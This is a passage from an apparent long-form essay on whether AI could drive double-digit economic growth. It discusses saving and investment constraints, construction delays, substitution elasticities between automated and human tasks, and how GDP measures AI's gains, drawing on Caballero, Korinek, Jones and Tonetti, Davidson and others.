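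Seth Benzell, who also criticized GATE, thinks saving could fall instead. In a review for The Unjournal of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, he praised the paper's model but objected that it assumes a constant saving rate, which he said "isn't well grounded". In Benzell's own models, young people save out of their wages and old people spend what they have saved. As automation moves income from wages to capital, the young have less to save. Investment may fall so much that later generations end up poorer despite the better technology.

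The table shows how much the two views differ. The saving rates are made up for illustration, and each entry is national saving as a share of income.

| Who saves | Capital share 35% | Capital share 60% | Capital share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners save 50%, workers 10% | 24% | 34% | 46% |
| Workers save 30%, retired owners nothing | 19.5% | 12% | 3% |

American wealth fits both descriptions in part. The richest tenth of households own about two-thirds of it, which favors high saving, but people aged 55 and over also own most of it. Companies can reinvest profits whatever the age of their shareholders, though shareholders who want to spend can sell their shares. Even in the first row, saving stays below 50 percent of income when capital receives 90 percent of income.

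### Caballero's model of a boom that pays for itself

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), capital owners' savings can sustain a much larger capital stock, but only after a boom has built it. AI capital does work that people used to do, so while companies are adopting it, each addition supplies more labor to work with the rest of the capital, and the return on capital doesn't fall. Eventually companies run into limits on data, power or their ability to reorganize, and diminishing returns resume.

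Workers in the model spend all their wages. Capital owners value wealth for its own sake, and the richer they are, the lower the return they accept:

long-run interest rate = ρ / (1 + θW)

W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their discount rate and θ is the strength of their desire for wealth. If ρ is 6 percent and θW is 1, the interest rate is 3 percent. If their wealth doubles, the interest rate falls to 2 percent.

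The economy can settle in a low-capital or a high-capital state. In the low-capital state, owners are too poor to accept the return that AI offers, so companies hardly use AI. In the high-capital state, owners are rich enough to hold a large capital stock at a low return. A threshold separates the two states, and if the economy starts below it, investors with accurate expectations never move the economy above it.

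Excessive optimism about AI can push the capital stock past the threshold for reaching the high-capital state, which could leave the country permanently richer even after the bubble bursts. If investors overestimate the return on AI, share prices rise, companies build more and the interest rate goes up. Disappointing results then gradually reduce their optimism. If the capital stock passes the threshold before the optimism fades, share prices fall but the capital remains, and the economy moves on to the high-capital state with higher wages and a lower interest rate. If the optimism fades first, the capital stock shrinks back to its old level.

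Caballero's numbers are illustrative, so the model can't show whether today's boom is large enough. Capital owners also have to finance the boom by consuming less. In the United States, they receive about 35 percent of national income, so they couldn't finance investment of 50 percent of GDP even if they consumed nothing.

The low interest rate at the end of the boom is also weak evidence about sustained fast growth, because output in the high-capital state is high but no longer growing, and investment only replaces what wears out. In Korinek's automated economy, the number of machines can grow without limit, so the interest rate stays high. The two models differ mainly in whether companies run out of places to use AI.

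### Capital from abroad

A country that adopts AI early could draw on other countries' savings. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models 17 regions that cover nearly all of the world economy. In its main scenario, automation proceeds ten times as fast as it otherwise would, and capital's share of American income rises from 34 percent to 60 percent by 2060.

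Companies in each region adopt the new technology when labor is expensive and capital is cheap. American companies do so immediately, but China, where labor is cheaper, can't adopt it profitably until 2046. By 2050, US GDP is between 71 and 75 percent higher than it would have been, or about two percentage points of extra growth a year. World GDP hardly changes. People everywhere save less because they expect to be richer, while the adopting regions want to invest more, so interest rates rise sharply. Capital leaves the countries that still use older technology, and their growth slows.

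In the simulation, global investment is lower until mid-century than it would be without AI. This result depends on Benzell and Ye treating automation as a more capital-intensive way of producing. Cheap AI workers might be worth adopting even where wages are low, in which case China would compete for the same savings much earlier.

Foreign investment on the scale needed for the higher growth projections would be unprecedented. Raising American investment from 22 to 50 percent of GDP would take about $9.4 trillion a year. The world saves about 27 percent of its output, so if foreigners paid for all of the increase, they would have to send the United States around 40 percent of their savings, or a little over 10 percent of their combined GDP. Britain, the leading foreign lender before the First World War, sent about 9 percent of its output abroad at its peak. Foreign owners would also receive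 the profits on what they financed, so American incomes would grow more slowly than American GDP.

Capital that flows into one country comes from another, so the world as a whole cannot invest more than it saves. When the United States imports more than it exports, the rest of the world must export more than it imports. If every country tried to invest more than it saved, interest rates would rise until some of them invested less or saved more. Investment can take a larger share of world output only if consumption takes a smaller one. Raising investment from 27 to 50 percent of output would cut consumption by almost a third at first.

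## Whether construction and demand could keep pace

Saving half of a country's output would only provide the money for fast growth. Builders would still have to turn the money into working power plants, factories and data centers, and people would have to want what these produce.

### Construction times

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a large data center in Memphis running in about four months by putting the computers in an existing factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines. A new data center usually takes about two years, and the supply of chips and electricity takes longer to expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began producing chips at its first Arizona factory in late 2024, about three and a half years after breaking ground. Makers of large gas turbines had so many orders in 2025 that new customers had to wait until near the end of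 the decade for delivery. The two newest American nuclear reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten years to build.

Such delays raise the required investment rate only a little in a slow-growing economy but a lot in a fast-growing one, because builders must start today on the capital that a much larger economy will need when they finish. The table shows the factor by which delays multiply this rate, assuming that builders spend the money evenly over the construction period.

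| Construction time | At 2% growth | At 15% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.02 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 years | 1.04 times | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 years | 1.1 times | 2.2 times | 4.9 times |

If all capital took four years to build, 15 percent growth would require investing about 94 percent of GDP instead of 70 percent. A country could instead keep investment the same and accept slower growth. Investment that would support 30 percent growth without delays would support about 23 percent with two-year projects and 19 percent with four-year ones. So Erdil and Besiroglu are right that delays alone wouldn't rule out very fast growth, but they would slow it considerably.

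Building quickly also raises prices. GATE includes this effect as adjustment costs, and Carollo and colleagues found it in memory chips. The chief executive of the power company NextEra said in 2025 that a new gas plant cost about three times as much as in 2022. If rapid building made all new capital 25 percent more expensive relative to other goods, the investment needed for 15 percent growth would rise from 70 to about 88 percent of GDP, even without delays.

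### The fastest build-outs on record

Single products have grown far faster than whole economies. The growth rates in the table are approximate.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips | Six years to early 2026 | 130% |
| US output of military aircraft | 1940–44 | 100% |
| World solar power capacity | 2014–24 | 28% |
| China's electricity generation | 2000–10 | 12% |
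| US electricity generation | 1950–70 | 8% |

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. They did this by taking workers, metal and machine tools from other industries, which an economy can't do for everything at once. Growth in solar power and AI chips started from a very small base. China's power system is a better guide than any of these to what a whole economy can build, and it grew only slightly faster than Chinese GDP.

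By historical standards, the AI buildout itself looks feasible. The 183 gigawatts in Van Nieuwerburgh's central projection would require electricity equal to more than a third of what the United States now generates. Supplying it by 2032 would mean expanding generation by about 4 percent a year, half the American pace of the 1950s and 1960s. But if an economy grew by 15 percent a year and its electricity use grew at the same rate, it would have to double its power supply every five years, faster than China did in its best decade.

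### Machines that build machines

AI could speed up construction by planning the work and, with robots, doing it. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*. AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories on their own, and finally nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the molecular scale, takes over production. The two authors expect these stages to begin after AI has accelerated its own research, and to progress more slowly than that acceleration.

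*The industrial explosion* argues that physical output might rise about tenfold during the first stage, as better guidance doubles what each worker produces, better-run organizations triple output, and twice as many people do manual work. A tenfold rise over ten years would mean growth of 26 percent a year. But the tripling from better-run organizations is hard to believe. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, plants near the top of the productivity range make about twice as much from the same inputs as plants near the bottom. Tripling average productivity would therefore take more than spreading today's best management.

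For the stage with full automation, AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. It calculates how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to produce more of each, and estimates that physical output would double roughly once a year if labor cost nothing.

In the growth equation for an automated economy, doubling in a year with 5 percent depreciation requires a capital-output ratio of about 0.95 if industry reinvests all its output, and 0.48 if it reinvests half. The American ratio is about 3.1. However, that figure includes houses and roads, which needn't double every year, and robots could keep factories running day and night. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* points out that cheap, disposable infrastructure would also make more sense in a fast-growing economy.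 There is little reason to pay for a building that lasts fifty years if industry will be a thousand times larger in ten.

Some people in the industry expect the whole economy to grow at similar speeds. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

The input-output estimate covers only physical output, a minority of American GDP, and applies only once robots can do all the work. If the first capable robots could replace 1 percent of the workforce, their number would have to double every year for almost seven years to replace all of it. Until then, the pace of construction would depend on human builders and today's supply chains.

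### When some tasks become free

Even unlimited production of some things wouldn't make output unlimited. Suppose the economy consists of many tasks, and w is the share of spending that each one receives at the start. If c is a task's cost compared with its starting cost, and P is the cost of producing the whole economy's output on the same scale, then

P^(1−e) = sum of w × c^(1−e)

Here e is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and colleagues use this formula with an e of 0.5.

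Suppose half of all tasks, measured by spending, become free, so their c falls to zero. If e is 0, people need the tasks in fixed proportions and P falls to one half. If e is 0.5, the square root of P is one half, so P falls to one quarter. With P at one quarter, the same workers and machines can produce at most four times as much. Spread over 15 years, that is growth of 9.7 percent a year, on top of any growth that would have happened anyway.

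For output to rise fourfold, the workers and machines that did the free tasks must move to the remaining ones. If they stay idle, output only doubles.

| Elasticity (e) | Output if freed workers and machines stay idle | Output if they move | Growth over 15 years if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 2 times | 4.7% a year |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 9.7% |
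| 0.67 | 4 times | 8 times | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times | 20.3% |

The elasticity therefore determines whether automating half the economy produces ordinary growth or 15 years of explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues report that published estimates range from below one to above one. If it is above one, free tasks could replace the others entirely, and this limit on output would disappear.

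### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". They prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, and making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by only 0.9 percent at that elasticity, or 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. Making half of all labor free, which roughly represents office work and amounts to a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50 percent at 0.5.

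These calculations assume that nothing else changes, so the office workers whom AI replaces do no other work. If they and their equipment were equally useful elsewhere, the gains would be about 78 and 125 percent. The actual gains would probably fall in between, since few accountants can quickly become electricians.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would not have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks that year. Machines improve faster than people, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines do it. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's assessment of which tasks companies automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

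They then run two simulations of the future in which automation produces new ideas that lead to further automation. If machines improve as they have across private business, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, reports newer results for the fast case, in which growth reaches 13 percent.

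The investment rate in these simulations is only 20 percent of GDP. Growth comes more from better machines than from more of them, so the fast case does not need the enormous investment that the required-investment formula implies. But that case starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so it is not a forecast for the present economy, which is improving more slowly.

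Growth in the slow case is modest, but it is also close to the point where it would eventually explode, which happens in this model if a measure of feedback exceeds 1. The measure is 2.06 in the fast case and 0.95 in the slow one. The slow case would pass 1 if ideas improved machines even a tenth more than Jones and Tonetti assume.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply by a blogger who heard Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It argues that general-purpose robots will match people at most physical work around 2030, and that once no essential task needs a person, the elasticity between human and automated tasks stops mattering and the remaining limits are things like energy. The second step is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth explodes only after machines take over the last human tasks. But Jones and Tonetti expect people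 to keep doing some tasks for several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia at night, while the blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth depends on.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively and that textbook growth theory allows the economy to do the same, but they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. At that rate, output would roughly double in 15 years. The cost formula gives the same increase if half of all tasks become free and people need tasks in fixed proportions.

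They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The main doubt about fast automation is how soon robots will be ready. Davidson argues that AI could raise physical output before robots are ready, by guiding plumbers, builders and factory workers through each job. Skilled workers earn much more than unskilled ones, which suggests that good guidance is worth a lot.

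Spending may also move away from what AI makes cheap. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that a growing share will go to a "relational sector", where customers value the person who provides the service. On the supply side, *The task is not the job* adds that a job can survive even when AI does most of its tasks. Both effects would keep people in production and slow growth, though they might not slow it much. If a fifth of spending still required people and everything else became free, the cost formula gives a tenfold rise in output with an elasticity of 0.3 and a 25-fold rise with 0.5. A tenfold rise over 15 years is 16.6 percent a year. Davidson also expects AI to go on to provide new things that people would pay heavily for, such as much longer lives.

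Weak demand is harder to dismiss. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, cited by Diane Coyle in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, and unemployment reaches 12 percent. Coyle objects that most studies estimate how much more people can produce with AI, but few examine what the extra production is for. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas explains how output could even fall if income moves from workers, who spend most of it, to owners of capital who already have all they want. Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out this effect.

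Those who expect fast growth can answer that owners can invest the income they don't spend, and that an economy building at record speed needs a great deal of investment. Orders for machines can replace orders for consumer goods, but only while companies expect to sell what the machines will make. Governments could support that expectation by taxing capital income and distributing the revenue to households.

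Cyberattacks would matter most if they shut down payment systems or power grids for long periods. Defenders can also use AI. An economy growing by 15 percent a year would make up a 5 percent loss of output in about four months. Repeated attacks would do more harm, because companies might stop trusting AI with important work.

Korinek and colleagues' findings on automated research support the doubters. Even in their extreme scenario, faster research raises labor productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030, because scientists still have to do physical experiments. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include more of that feedback, and one of their simulations produces a singularity within six years.

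That extreme scenario also shows that the five assumptions needn't all hold, since growth reaches 15 percent with hardly any help from research and no rapid progress in robotics. But growth reaches that rate for only one year, and investment averages about 75 percent of GDP. Moll and Imas's argument is stronger for growth that continues for a decade, when office work alone would no longer be enough.

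### Benjamin Jones's doubts about 30 percent

Benjamin Jones, an economist who has worked with Charles Jones on AI and growth, reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth and judged 30 percent growth very unlikely. The report treats the past tenfold acceleration, from about 0.3 to 3 percent a year, as some precedent for another. Jones replied that the ratio depends on a poorly known starting point and could be almost anything if ancient growth was close to zero. He argued that the record shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson conceded that the ratio is uncertain, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3 percent growth.

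Jones also noted that with 30 percent annual growth, people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years, whereas Americans today are perhaps 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation. Airports replaced stables over generations, but an economy growing this fast would have to replace its airports with something far better within a few years. The owners of the old equipment would resist, as would pilots, doctors and lawyers whose skills lost their value. Davidson answered that AI could provide expert medical, legal and business advice without much new infrastructure, and that places that allowed it would pull ahead of those that didn't.

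Jones's main objection is about bottlenecks. Self-driving cars would free drivers for other work, but a million more cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster. That would take a new way of traveling, and inventing one may require experiments that can't be sped up. Jones calculates that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income per person by only 50 percent, while Davidson calculates that it would quadruple it. Both results follow from Jones and Tonetti's formula, the first if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.37 and the second if it is about 0.67. The disagreement therefore depends on this elasticity, which economists haven't measured well.

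Jones and Davidson ended up closer to agreement than they began. Jones granted that 30 percent growth was more plausible for a decade or so than for longer, and Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow an expansion limited to services.

### Why GDP may miss much of the gain

Computers now have about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an article by Charles Jones. Yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870. Part of the reason is that statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of recent spending. When a good becomes very cheap and people don't buy proportionally more of it, its share shrinks, and further improvements add little to measured growth. Jones shows that computing and related technology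 has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent of the US economy since the 1980s, because falling prices offset the enormous increase in quantity.

Suppose AI services start at 20 percent of spending, their price halves every year, and the elasticity is 0.5.

| Years from the start | AI services' share of spending | Percentage points added to growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 13.9 |
| 2 | 11% | 7.7 |
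| 4 | 6% | 4.1 |
| 6 | 3% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.5 |

Growth starts in double digits and then fades, although the technology improves as quickly in the tenth year as in the first. Measured output rises by about 54 percent over the decade, but it would rise almost ninefold if valued at the first year's prices. American statisticians used a fixed year's prices until 1996, when they changed methods partly because the old one exaggerated growth from computers. The newer method better reflects what people gain, because the thousandth AI-written report is worth much less to its reader than the first.

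GDP leaves out some real gains. If a family asks a free AI system about a contract instead of paying a lawyer $500, the family gets its answer, but GDP no longer includes the $500 fee. Korinek and colleagues note that GDP largely excludes household use of AI. It counts longer and healthier lives only through what people spend on treatment and what they earn in the extra years. Statisticians also struggle to value products that didn't exist the year before.

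Such gains could make people much better off without deciding the August 2026 bet, which depends on official GDP. They also can't repay the companies that built the data centers, because a benefit that nobody pays for brings in no revenue.
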